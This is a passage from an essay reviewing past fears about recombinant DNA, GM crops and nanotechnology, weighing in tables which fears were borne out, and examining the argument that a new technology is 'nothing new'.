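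The fear of cellulose-digesting bacteria came from letters that scientists exchanged before Asilomar. Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric wanted to give E. coli genes for breaking down cellulose, the tough material in plant cell walls. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pointed out that undigested cellulose is the roughage that keeps the bowel healthy. He reasoned that if such bacteria settled in the human gut, they might increase bowel disease, including cancer. Chakrabarty replied that they might also let hungry people get energy from plants they could not otherwise digest.

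Nobody tested Curtiss's fear as directly as Pollack's, but it similarly required a laboratory strain to escape and establish itself in people. Decades of work with K-12 suggest that this is very unlikely. Deliberately putting the genes into a hardier gut bacterium would need a separate assessment.

One fear was that laboratories would create drug-resistant bacteria that escaped or passed their resistance to the germs of serious diseases. Resistant infections have since become a grave medical problem, mainly because of the heavy use of antibiotics and the exchange of resistance genes among wild bacteria. There is no documented case in which a recombinant DNA experiment was responsible, so the rise in these infections does not bear out the warning, which blamed the wrong cause.

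### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. Yet Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, quotes him as calling recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". Berg later explained to Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare.

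The working group on bacteria disagreed. Its members wrote that military uses were perhaps the greatest hazard and asked for an international treaty against them. The organisers left this out of the draft statement. When participants objected in the final session, Baltimore answered that opinion at the meeting was split and that some people saw the issue as one of free inquiry. Berg offered a sentence that did not mention weapons but said that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and the meeting accepted it.

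The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union was a party to it. Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, and at the end one of them said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Cobb reports that before the conference the Soviet government had started a secret programme called FERMENT to develop weapons with recombinant DNA, and that it had some success.

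The fear that a government would use the technique to make weapons was therefore borne out, but the harm people feared from those weapons has not occurred so far. Imperiale and Casadevall write that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the fifty years since the convention took effect. Baltimore told Grace that natural germs are still more promising as weapons than engineered ones. The most accurate of the fears was one that the Asilomar meeting had declined to discuss, though a warning from the meeting would probably not have stopped a secret state programme.

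People had also worried about human genetic engineering before Berg planned his experiment. In 1969 a Harvard team that had isolated a single gene used the occasion to warn the public about the manipulation of human heredity. Leon Kass, a writer on medical ethics, raised a subtler concern with Berg after they met at a dinner at Singer's home in 1970. Kass worried less about bad people misusing gene therapy than about the social consequences of using it for good ends, such as more screening and more laboratory control over having children. Berg and Singer defend leaving all this out of Asilomar, saying that time was short and the applications were "so speculative and certainly not imminent".

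They came within a generation. In 1994 Francis Crick, who discovered DNA's structure with Watson, told a correspondent that doctors could already alter the DNA of a few consenting patients with life-threatening diseases. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first babies whose genes had been edited as embryos, and scientists around the world condemned the experiment. So far no government has imposed genetic engineering on its citizens, and few parents could choose it if they wanted to. It is too early to say whether Kass was right.

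| Fear | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gut bacteria spread cancer | No known case; mice given bacteria with a tumour virus's genes were not infected | Not borne out |
| Cellulose-digesting E. coli damages people's bowels | No known case, though the evidence is mostly indirect | Not borne out |
| Laboratories spread drug resistance | Resistance spread widely, but from other causes | Not borne out |
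| Governments use the technique to make weapons | The Soviet Union did | Borne out |
| Engineered weapons cause mass death | No known attack by a state | Unresolved |
| Human genetic engineering leads to coercion or a new eugenics | Some patients and a few embryos altered; no coercion | Unresolved |

### Needless alarm or reasonable caution

Watson came to regret the affair. He recalled that the rules delayed his experiments by about two years and that "for a couple of years I just thought about regulations, not about science". Boyer called Asilomar a nightmare, and his collaborator Stanley Cohen said it had turned a scientific question into a sort of witch hunt, in which people with contrary opinions were afraid to speak. The critics had some good evidence even in 1975, since Anderson's results on K-12 pointed to the right conclusion. Imperiale and Casadevall admire what Asilomar achieved,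 but they also judge that its fears of Frankenstein-type microbes were "greatly overstated".

In a March 1977 television interview, recounted in the magazine Distillations, Berg said of the caution that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do" but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH while it enforced and then relaxed the guidelines, argues that a fair judge must disregard both the absence of disasters since 1975 and the great benefits of the research.

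By that rule, the moratorium is easier to defend than the regulations that followed. It lasted about seven months and affected only some experiments, at a time when few of the people doing them knew much about infectious disease. The regulations stayed strict until the end of 1978, at least a year after the Falmouth specialists had dismissed the main hazard, and Watson's complaint is strongest about that last period. Still, the delay was short compared with the decades of research that followed, and Berg and Singer attribute the slow arrival of useful products to the difficulty of the science.

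### Who decided

Another criticism is that the scientists should not have been the ones to judge the hazards, even if they judged them sensibly. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter, signed by several biologists, arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. Participants never formally discussed it. Many of them had an interest in keeping others out, because the lawyers had warned that government would step in if the scientists failed to act. Some also had money at stake. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

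Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's lasting legacy is this habit of self-regulation rather than any particular rule. In Hurlbut's account, scientists who govern themselves may win the public's acquiescence and protect their freedom for a while, but they eventually breed distrust. The history supports the first claim better than the second. Many of the scientists hoped Congress would not pass a law restricting the research, and it never did. It is harder to show that Asilomar caused later distrust, of GM crops for instance, because people had other reasons for it, and Berg believed that the scientists' openness had earned them trust.

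The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to answer such criticism. Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that they gathered more than 300 people, including social scientists, artists, regulators and 60 younger researchers, and put biological weapons on the programme. Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise the meeting, described three competing ways of remembering the 1975 meeting: as a model of responsibility, as a needless disruption of science, and as a self-serving way to escape regulation.

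Some participants were worried about a new danger, "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the natural molecules, which might evade the immune system. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had recently joined a call for a moratorium on it. Imperiale doubted that anything like the original conference could happen again. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), he said that only a tiny number of people could do the work in 1975, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread.

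## GM crops and nanotechnology: the fears and the outcomes

At Asilomar, biologists planned to keep engineered organisms inside the laboratory. Twenty years later farmers were sowing engineered crops over millions of hectares, which gave the feared harms far more chance to appear. By 2015 GM varieties grew on about 12 per cent of the world's planted cropland, according to *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the National Academies' review of two decades of evidence.

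Nearly all of these crops have one or both of two traits. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate (sold by Monsanto as Roundup), so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt crops make a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that kills certain insects when they eat the plant. The committee refused to give a single verdict on GM crops because the two traits have different effects, and those effects are little help in predicting the effects of a third trait.

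### Food safety

The most publicised fear was that GM food would make people ill. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that eating GM potatoes had stunted rats and weakened their immune systems. His employer suspended him, saying he had no evidence and was confused about experiments that nobody had done. Farmers Weekly's *Review of work of GM scientist* (1999) quoted his warning that people who eat GM food are "unwitting guinea pigs in a mass experiment".

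The potatoes contained a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a type of protein that can poison insects. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, sent the data to six specialists and published its conclusions in *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999). The GM potatoes had almost 20 per cent less protein than ordinary ones, so in the longer trial the experimenters had to give the rats eating them extra protein. Any difference between the groups could have come from these differences in diet. The experimenters also used too few rats for so many diets and chose the wrong statistical tests, and apparently the people taking the measurements knew which rats had eaten what. Pusztai and a colleague later published some of the work in The Lancet. The Society's president, Aaron Klug, objected that the study still had no control group on a low-protein diet, as edie's *Royal Society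 criticises Lancet publication of GM research* reported.

The Society added that even a flawless experiment on one potato, one gene and one kind of animal could not have shown that GM food in general was harmful. It also declined to conclude from a bad experiment that GM food was safe, and said that each food needed its own assessment.

A second alarm came in 2012, when the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues reported a two-year experiment on 200 rats. Some rats ate NK603, a glyphosate-tolerant maize, either sprayed with Roundup or unsprayed, and others drank water containing small amounts of Roundup. Photographs of rats with huge tumours appeared in newspapers around the world. Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2014) report in *Republished study* that treated females died two to three times as often as untreated ones and developed large mammary tumours earlier and more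 often.

Each group had only ten rats of each sex, however, and they were Sprague-Dawley rats, a strain that often develops tumours without any treatment. Five of the ten untreated females had mammary tumours, compared with seven of the ten that ate the least GM maize and eight of the ten that ate the most. A difference of two or three rats between groups this small can easily arise by chance. In one group that drank Roundup, all ten females had tumours. That result is harder to attribute to chance, but there were nine treated groups, which made a striking result in at least one of them more likely.

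The journal's editor examined the raw data, found no fraud, and retracted the paper in November 2013, calling its results inconclusive (*Elsevier Announces Article Retraction from Journal Food and Chemical Toxicology*, 2013). Another journal reprinted the paper in 2014 to allow debate, without endorsing it. Séralini and colleagues defended their study by pointing out that Monsanto had used the same strain of rat, and taken measurements from the same number of rats, in its own 90-day study of NK603. That is a fair criticism of Monsanto's study, since a trial too small to show harm is also too small to rule it out, but it does not make the finding about tumours any more reliable.

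The European Commission then paid for a larger experiment. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, fed NK603 for two years to groups of 50 male and 50 female rats from a strain less prone to tumours. They found 22 cases of mammary tumours in the control females, 25 in those whose diet was one-third GM maize, and 19 in those that ate the same amount of GM maize sprayed with Roundup. Early deaths among males looked worrying, with 27 of the 50 on the larger ration of sprayed maize dying early, compared with 18 of the controls. But fewer females died early on that diet than in the control group, 17 compared with 24. The totals for both sexes were 44 and 42, and an experiment with so many comparisons will produce a few such differences by chance.

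Rat studies are only indirect evidence about people, but by 2016 North Americans had been eating GM food for about twenty years. The National Academies' committee compared health records from the United States and Canada with those from Britain and western Europe, where people ate little GM food. Cancer rates had changed in much the same way in both regions. Autism and coeliac disease had increased similarly in the United States and Britain, and the committee found no sign that GM food had increased obesity, diabetes, kidney disease or allergies. Farm animals' health records also showed no decline after GM feed was introduced.

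Such comparisons can miss a small or slow effect, as the committee acknowledged. But they make a large effect very unlikely, so the evidence does not support the fear about the crops now on sale. The safety of glyphosate is a separate dispute. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic, while the European Food Safety Authority judged a cancer risk unlikely.

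### Monarch butterflies

In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University described a small experiment on the monarch, an orange butterfly that many Americans know from school. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which often grows in and beside maize fields, where the wind blows pollen onto it. The researchers dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt maize, judging the amount by eye, and put young caterpillars on them. After four days 56 per cent of these caterpillars were alive, compared with all of those on leaves with ordinary pollen or none.

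Losey received about 60 calls in a few days, according to The Scientist's *Bt or not Bt ... Transgenic Corn vs. Monarch Butterflies*. American Scientist's *Ecology of Transgenic Crops* (2001) recounts that opponents of GM crops presented the result as evidence of a potentially devastating effect on the environment, while supporters largely dismissed it. The experiment showed that Bt pollen could kill monarchs, which was not very surprising because Bt crops are meant to kill the caterpillars of certain moths. It did not show how much pollen caterpillars eat in real fields, and neither side had that key measurement.

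Industry and American regulators organised joint research into whether Bt maize pollen harmed monarch butterflies, according to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*. The researchers spent two years in the field. They worked out how many monarchs fed in and near maize, and took into account that Bt varieties then made up 19 per cent of North American maize. *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations* (2001) concluded that the effect of the varieties on sale was negligible. Toma, in *GM corn field studies endorse safety*, mentions one possible exception, a hybrid that might harm caterpillars without killing them. Farmers planted little of it, and it soon left the market. EFSA still recommends a gap of 20 metres between Bt maize and protected habitats, but its *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report* describes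 the risk as largely hypothetical, because nobody has identified a species sensitive enough to be in danger.

Monarch numbers fell anyway. Most monarchs that breed east of the Rocky Mountains spend the winter crowded together on trees in a few Mexican forests, so researchers estimate the population from the area of forest it occupies. That area shrank by more than 80 per cent between 1999 and 2016, according to *Interpreting surveys to estimate the size of the monarch butterfly population*.

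Karen Oberhauser, an entomologist who had worked on the 2001 assessment, mainly blames the other kind of GM crop, the herbicide-tolerant varieties. Oberhauser (2026), in *Eastern North American Monarch Butterfly Conservation Needs and Opportunities*, explains that in the 1980s and 1990s most milkweed in the Upper Midwest grew in maize and soybean fields, because the usual weeding methods did not kill it. Herbicide-tolerant crops allowed farmers to spray after the crop had come up, and the milkweed soon disappeared. These varieties rose from 7 per cent of American soybeans and none of the maize in 1996 to more than 90 per cent of both by 2014.

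Some researchers doubt this explanation because several summer counts of monarchs, up to about 2015, found no decline, which suggests that the butterflies were dying on the autumn journey to Mexico. Oberhauser replies that as milkweed vanished from the fields, the remaining monarchs may have crowded into the places where people count them. Volunteers tag monarchs in autumn, and the share of these that reach Mexico has not fallen, which suggests that the journey has not become more deadly. But the groups that rest together during the migration have shrunk most in the south, as they would if more were dying on the way. Weather, insecticides and logging in Mexico have also played a part. In 2016 the National Academies' committee considered the link to glyphosate unproven but did not rule it out. Later studies over longer periods have found summer declines in the Midwest and Northeast, which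 strengthens the case that the loss of milkweed contributed.

The monarch population has recovered a little. The area the butterflies covered in Mexico grew by 64 per cent in the winter of 2025–26 (Howes, *'Scientists are cautiously optimistic' about butterflies after recent WWF report*, 2026). It reached 2.93 hectares, according to ECOticias' *Millones de mariposas monarca recorren estos días hasta 4.800 kilómetros* (2026), compared with about 20 hectares in the best winter of the past thirty years.

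GM crops probably did serious harm to monarch butterflies, through the weedkiller sprayed on the crops rather than through poisonous pollen. In the late 1990s English Nature, the British government's adviser on wildlife, was already worried that herbicide-tolerant crops would clear fields of the weeds on which insects and birds depend. Government trials on about 200 fields, published in 2003, found fewer weeds, bees and butterflies in herbicide-tolerant beet and spring rape than in ordinary fields of those crops, but more weeds in herbicide-tolerant maize. American studies have found about as many kinds of weed in GM fields as in others, but a field can lose nearly all its milkweed without that number changing much.

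### Resistant weeds and insects

Weed scientists and entomologists worried that if farmers used the same poison every year, the few weeds or insects that survived would leave the most offspring, and the poison would eventually stop working. This less dramatic worry seldom reached the front pages.

Four Monsanto scientists answered this worry in 1997, arguing in *Weed Technology* that resistance to glyphosate was unlikely to become a problem. Farmers had used it for more than twenty years without a confirmed case, and the changes engineers had made to produce tolerant crops seemed too complicated to arise in nature. Other scientists could check this argument, and it turned out to be wrong. In 2000 a resistant form of horseweed appeared in soybean fields in Delaware. Weeds had evolved defences that the engineers had not used. Palmer amaranth, a pigweed, carries many extra copies of the gene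 for the enzyme that glyphosate blocks. Ian Heap's international database now lists more than 50 species with resistant populations. Some of these populations evolved in orchards and other places where nobody grew GM crops, so the crops are responsible for only part of the total. The amount of herbicide per hectare fell when farmers first adopted tolerant crops, but the National Academies' committee found that the reductions generally did not last.

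American regulators took the warning about insects seriously and required two precautions. Bt plants had to contain enough poison to kill insects that had inherited only partial resistance, and farmers had to plant some ordinary crop nearby, called a refuge, where susceptible insects could survive. A rare fully resistant insect would then probably mate with a susceptible one from the refuge, and their partly resistant offspring would die on the Bt plants.

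The precaution seems to have worked where farmers followed it. In Arizona, where cotton growers planted refuges, a caterpillar called the pink bollworm remained susceptible to Bt cotton for years. In India, where most farmers neglected the refuges, resistance to two Bt toxins became widespread in the same pest. Because the pest and the kind of crop were the same in both places, this comparison is much better evidence about a precaution than the record of recombinant DNA. Elsewhere the precaution has often been missing or too weak. In 2023 the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and two colleagues reviewed 73 combinations of pest, toxin and country. By 2020 resistance had made Bt crops less effective in 26 of them, up from 3 in 2005. Another 17 showed early signs of resistance, and in the remaining 30 the pests had not become less susceptible.

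### Gene flow and seed companies

Critics also warned that engineered genes would spread beyond the fields planted with modified crops. In 2006 traces of a herbicide-tolerant rice that the US authorities had not approved turned up in American rice, and several countries restricted imports. Bayer, the German company that owned the unapproved rice, later agreed to pay American growers up to 750 million dollars. In 2010 ecologists surveying roadsides in North Dakota found canola, a kind of oilseed rape, growing wild at nearly half their stops, and 80 per cent of the plants they tested contained engineered genes. Two plants had a combination of engineered genes that no company sold, presumably because of cross-breeding.

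The harm so far has been mostly commercial. Growers of organic and other non-GM crops can lose the higher prices they charge if GM traces appear in their harvest. The National Academies' committee found that the United States had not settled who should pay for this. Little evidence supports the more alarming prediction that "superweeds" would overrun wild habitats. There is good reason to doubt it for the most common trait, weedkiller tolerance, which helps a plant only where people spray that weedkiller. However, plant invasions can take many decades to develop, and a gene for drought resistance might help plants spread in the wild.

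The warning that GM crops would give a few companies more power over seed came true more clearly. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture reported in 2023 that two companies, Bayer and Corteva, supplied the seed for 72 per cent of American maize land and 66 per cent of soybean land between 2018 and 2020. From 1990 to 2020, seed prices for the crops that are now mostly GM rose by 463 per cent, while the prices farmers received for their crops rose by 56 per cent.

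GM technology contributed to this by giving companies patented genes to sell and a reason to buy the seed firms whose varieties could carry them. But companies also patent ordinary varieties, mergers happened in many other industries, and part of the higher price pays for traits that save farmers work and spraying. The National Academies' committee asked for more research on whether concentration itself affects seed prices. It also noted that the supply of non-GM varieties in the United States and Brazil had shrunk but not disappeared.

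The promises had mixed results too. Bt crops reduced losses where insects were a serious problem, and farmers sprayed less insecticide, sometimes on neighbouring crops without the trait as well. Most farmers who adopted GM soybeans, cotton or maize gained financially, but the results varied widely. Herbicide-tolerant crops mainly made weeding simpler. GM crops have not fulfilled the larger promise of feeding the world. The committee found no sign in US statistics that GM traits had sped up the long-term growth in yields. Most of the traits that biologists have developed never reached the market, and Golden Rice, which supplies vitamin A, has barely reached farmers.

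| Fear about GM crops | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The food makes people ill | No difference from other food in animal trials or national health records | Not borne out |
| Bt pollen devastates monarch butterflies | Pollen did little harm, but weedkiller used on other GM crops removed their milkweed | Borne out in another form |
| Weeds and insects become resistant | Many weed species and a growing number of insect pests have | Borne out |
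| Engineered genes spread to other farms and roadsides | They have, with costly effects on trade | Borne out |
| Escaped genes create weeds that overrun wild habitats | Little evidence so far | Unresolved |
| A few companies dominate seed | Two companies supply most American maize and soybean seed | Borne out |

### Grey goo

The most famous fear about nanotechnology concerned assemblers, which nobody has built. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined them as devices smaller than a cell that would put molecules together one at a time. A single assembler would take too long to make anything visible, so some would have to copy themselves. Drexler described one that copies itself in a thousand seconds. If the copies did the same and their raw materials did not run out, they would number 68 billion in ten hours and outweigh the Earth in less than two days. The danger was that assemblers able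 to feed on living matter would keep multiplying until they had consumed the biosphere.

The idea reached a wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the magazine Wired. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that small groups could use these technologies, which would require knowledge instead of rare materials and large factories. He proposed that people give up some lines of research altogether.

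Also in 2000, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that self-copying machines consuming the biosphere quickly would give off enough heat to be noticed. Machines slow enough to cause only about 4°C of warming would need some 20 months to finish, which might leave time to act. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. They had seen no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and focused mostly on particles that companies were already making.

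That summer Drexler also revised the warning. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming machines. Small devices fixed in place inside a desktop factory could do the work, using purified chemicals and instructions from outside. These devices could not escape and multiply, any more than a printer part could. A runaway machine would have to move about, find its own raw materials and energy, and carry its own plans, and no manufacturer would have a reason to combine all these abilities. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that grey goo could not arise by accident, though somebody might one day build it on purpose, and they considered other weapons a more pressing danger. Drexler told the journal Nature that he regretted having used the term "grey goo".

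This specific argument, like Bernard Davis's about engineered bacteria, weakened the fear far more than the passage of time did. Grey goo has not appeared since 1986, but nobody has built the assemblers that could cause it, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that they were impossible. The danger therefore remains unresolved, even though the person who first described the accident no longer expects it.

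### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

The fear of toxic particles began in 1998, when a news article in the journal Science raised the question of whether carbon nanotubes might be the next asbestos. Carbon nanotubes are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into cylinders, thousands of times thinner than a hair and often much longer than they are wide. Asbestos fibres are dangerous because they are thin enough to travel deep into the lungs, too long for the body's scavenger cells to swallow, and too tough to dissolve. The trapped fibres cause inflammation for years, and some people eventually develop mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs or abdomen.

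In January 2003 the ETC Group published *The Big Down*, which called on governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials until they had assessed the effects. No government did so. The British academies did not support a halt either, but in 2004 they advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous. They also wanted independent experts to assess nanoparticles before companies put them in consumer products.

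In 2008, Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and their colleagues tested the comparison between nanotubes and asbestos. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice, because the lining there resembles the lining around the lungs and reacts to asbestos in the same way. Some mice received long, fairly straight nanotubes, and others short or tangled ones. Comparison groups received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres or fine, non-fibrous carbon particles. The long nanotubes caused inflammation within a day and small clumps of scar-like tissue within a week, much as long asbestos did. The short and tangled nanotubes caused little or no such reaction.

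The result supported the proposed mechanism, because the same carbon did harm in one shape but not in another. It also showed that "nanoparticles are toxic" was too broad a warning. But the experiment was a pilot study, as Poland and colleagues said. They put the nanotubes directly where they might do harm, so they did not show that inhaled nanotubes would get there, and a week is too short for cancer to develop.

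Japanese researchers have since filled part of the gap. In 2008 a team reported that a much larger injected dose of one type of long, stiff nanotube caused mesothelioma in mice bred to be prone to cancer. In 2016 another team reported that rats that inhaled the same type for two years developed more lung cancers than rats in clean air, although none developed mesothelioma of the chest.

Regulators acted before the evidence was complete. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended that workers breathe no more than one microgram of carbon nanotubes or nanofibres per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour day. This limit, which is not legally binding, was about the smallest amount that the institute's standard method could measure reliably, and the institute did not guarantee that it was harmless. In 2014 the WHO's cancer agency classed the long,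 stiff type, known as MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It found too little evidence to classify other nanotubes.

The animal experiments bear out the warning that some nanotubes can act like asbestos. Nobody has documented a human cancer caused by nanotubes, but mesothelioma typically appears several decades after people first breathe asbestos, and few people worked with nanotubes before 2000. It is therefore too early to say whether nanotubes have harmed people or whether workplace limits will prevent such harm.

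### Titanium dioxide

Manufacturers had added titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to sweets, chewing gum and pills for decades before anyone worried about nanotechnology. Up to half of the particles in the food-grade powder, called E171 in Europe, are small enough to count as nanoparticles. In 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA and therefore could not set a safe daily intake. The EU banned E171 from food in 2022. British and Canadian regulators examined much of the same evidence and saw no need for a ban, and in 2023 the international expert committee on food additives also declined to set a limit. These bodies disagreed with EFSA mainly about what to do when studies fail to rule out a harm, and about whether experiments with specially prepared nanoparticles apply to the powder people eat.

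A separate EU court case concerned whether titanium dioxide powder causes cancer when people inhale it. The European Commission had classified it as a suspected carcinogen in 2020, partly because rats that breathed large amounts of it developed lung tumours. Manufacturers objected, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. The judges found that the expert committee behind the classification had overlooked relevant factors when it used one important experiment to judge how far the dust had overloaded the rats' lungs. This mattered because almost any dust can cause tumours in rats if enough of it accumulates. The ruling did not affect the ban on the powder in food or establish that it is harmless.

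Nanotechnology has brought real benefits, but more modest ones than were promised. Chips now contain billions of transistors with parts a few nanometres thick, though chipmakers were already heading that way. Tiny fat particles carried the genetic material in the main Covid-19 vaccines, nanoparticles carry certain cancer drugs, and light-emitting nanocrystals improve the colours of television screens. None of this resembles the desktop factories that Drexler expected, or the end of disease and hunger that Bond promised in 2004.

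| Fear about nanotechnology | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying machines consume the living world | Nobody has built such machines; Drexler no longer expects an accident | Unresolved |
| Some nanotubes act like asbestos in the body | Long, stiff ones did so in mice and caused cancer in rodents | Borne out |
| Nanotubes cause cancer in people | No known case, but such cancers take decades to appear | Unresolved |
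| Titanium dioxide in food damages health | Regulators disagree about the evidence | Unresolved |

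## "It is nothing new"

People who want to calm fears of a new technology often point to something older that resembles it. Breeders altered crops long before genetic engineers did, and fires gave off tiny particles long before anyone manufactured them. If X is the new technology and Y the old one, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. X resembles Y.
2. Y proved manageable.
3. X has no relevant new property, meaning none that could do harm that Y did not.
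4. Therefore people can manage X by the same means.

The resemblance is nearly always real, because any two technologies have something in common. The older technology usually proved manageable, since the speaker chooses the comparison and has no reason to choose a disaster. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing relevant is new, which speakers seldom defend. Asbestos, for example, resembles wool in that people can spin and weave both. People have worn wool for thousands of years without getting lung disease, but asbestos sheds fibres that lodge in the lungs and do not dissolve.

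### Genes that already move

Supporters of recombinant DNA research argued that evolution had probably already produced many of the combinations biologists planned to make, since bacteria pass genes to one another in nature and those in the gut live among DNA from dead human cells. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, replied that he thought one thing was new. Nature seemed to keep the genes of bacteria apart from those of animals and plants, and biologists were about to remove that barrier.

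In 1977 Stanley Cohen and Shing Chang reported that living *E. coli* could cut and rejoin DNA with the same enzyme biologists used in the test tube. Cohen, who had helped invent gene splicing, took this as evidence that the laboratory method imitated nature. Critics objected that the bacteria had taken up foreign DNA only after laboratory treatment, so the experiment did not show how often this happens in the wild.

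Later discoveries showed that genes at least sometimes cross the barrier. A soil bacterium called *Agrobacterium* inserts its own genes into plants, and in 2015 Tina Kyndt and her colleagues found such genes in all 291 samples of cultivated sweet potato they tested. But natural gene exchange also spreads drug resistance between germs, so a natural process can still be harmful. The conclusion that biologists could manage the research was right, but the weakness of the laboratory strain and the mice that stayed uninfected were better reasons for it.

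### Breeding and substantial equivalence

The OECD's 1993 report *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology* turned the comparison with breeding into a procedure for judging food, called substantial equivalence. Regulators compare the new food with its closest traditional counterpart. They measure important nutrients and the natural poisons the crop is known to contain, such as the alkaloids in potatoes, and they examine the new trait. If the two foods are substantially equivalent, the new one "can be treated in the same manner with respect to safety" as the traditional one.

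The experts' own example was a potato modified with a plant virus gene to produce the virus's coat protein. Viruses often infect ordinary potatoes, so people have long eaten this protein without harm. The experts accepted the comparison only if the new potato did not contain grossly more of the protein than an infected one. The comparison applied only to the parts of the plant that people eat, and regulators still had to consider the alkaloids and starch. This is a much better argument than "breeding already modifies crops", because the experts specified what might do harm and how much would be too much.

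Regulators had a practical reason for relying on comparison. Laboratories can feed rats a pesticide at many times the human dose, but rats cannot eat that much potato, and a diet of little else makes them ill for other reasons. Critics thought the procedure too lenient. In October 1999, a team led by Erik Millstone of the University of Sussex called the idea "pseudo-scientific" in Nature, as Radford (1999) reported in the Guardian. A week later, five scientists, among them Anthony Trewavas, protested against the demand that GM crops pass the toxicity tests used for new drugs. They had a point, since hardly any traditional food has passed such tests.

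The next year the United Nations' food and health agencies asked 27 experts to review the procedure. FAO/WHO's *Safety aspects of genetically modified foods of plant origin* (2000) endorsed it but described it as a starting point that "is not a safety assessment in itself". Regulators must investigate the differences that the comparison finds, and it can miss some. When biologists altered a rice used for brewing sake to contain less of one protein, glutelin, the level of other proteins, the prolamins, rose unexpectedly. Standard measurements of total protein and amino acids would not have shown this change, which could affect nutrition or allergies if people ate the rice.

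The experts added that ordinary breeding produces surprises too. In 1970 the US Department of Agriculture withdrew Lenape, a conventionally bred potato, because it contained too much of a natural poison.

By testing for a specific danger, regulators and companies can find a problem that a comparison of nutrients alone would miss. The seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, for example, had added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to make animal feed more nutritious. In 1996 Julie Nordlee and her colleagues reported testing the new protein with blood serum from nine people allergic to Brazil nuts. Eight of the nine samples reacted, and the company abandoned the soybean.

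The procedure is also limited by design. Umweltbundesamt's *Evaluating Substantial Equivalence* (2002), from Austria's environment agency, describes a comparison of the plant's compounds, form and behaviour as a crop. The OECD's experts excluded environmental safety. A herbicide-tolerant soybean can be almost identical to an ordinary one as food but have a very different effect on the field, because it lets farmers spray away the milkweed. Conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops allow the same spraying, so this effect does not depend on genetic engineering itself.

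### Soot

Promoters of nanotechnology cited soot to show that tiny particles are nothing new, which was an odd way to reassure people. Fine particles from smoke and exhaust contribute to millions of early deaths a year, and in 2012 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer in people.

Some nanotubes were also new in a relevant way, because they were long and stiff enough to act like asbestos when Poland and colleagues injected them into mice. Fine carbon particles, which are much like soot, caused no such reaction. In the United States the legal workplace limit for carbon black, a manufactured form of soot, is 3.5 milligrams per cubic metre of air. In 2013 American safety officials recommended a limit for nanotubes that is 3,500 times lower.

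| Claim | Was the older case manageable? | Was anything relevant new? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria already exchange genes | Not always, since exchange spreads drug resistance | Apparently not, in the organisms that laboratories used | Right conclusion, weak reason |
| Breeding already modifies crops | Mostly | Not in the food on sale, but yes in how farmers could weed | Right about food, wrong about fields |
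| Soot already contains nanoparticles | No | Yes, the length and stiffness of some nanotubes | Wrong about those nanotubes |

People said "it is nothing new" in all three debates, whether or not anything relevant was new, so a listener learns little from hearing it.

### Revolutionary and familiar at once

Like Swierstra and Rip, the philosopher Robert Sparrow noticed that promoters announce a revolution and later play it down. He complained in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* (2007) that enthusiasts called nanotechnology revolutionary when they wanted support and familiar when people worried about the risks.

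The two descriptions do not always conflict. A crop can contain a gene new enough to patent and still be as safe to eat as its parent, because patent offices and food regulators assess different properties. The descriptions conflict when the property that makes a product valuable could also do harm. Manufacturers value nanotubes partly because they are long, thin and strong, and those same properties make some of them resemble asbestos.

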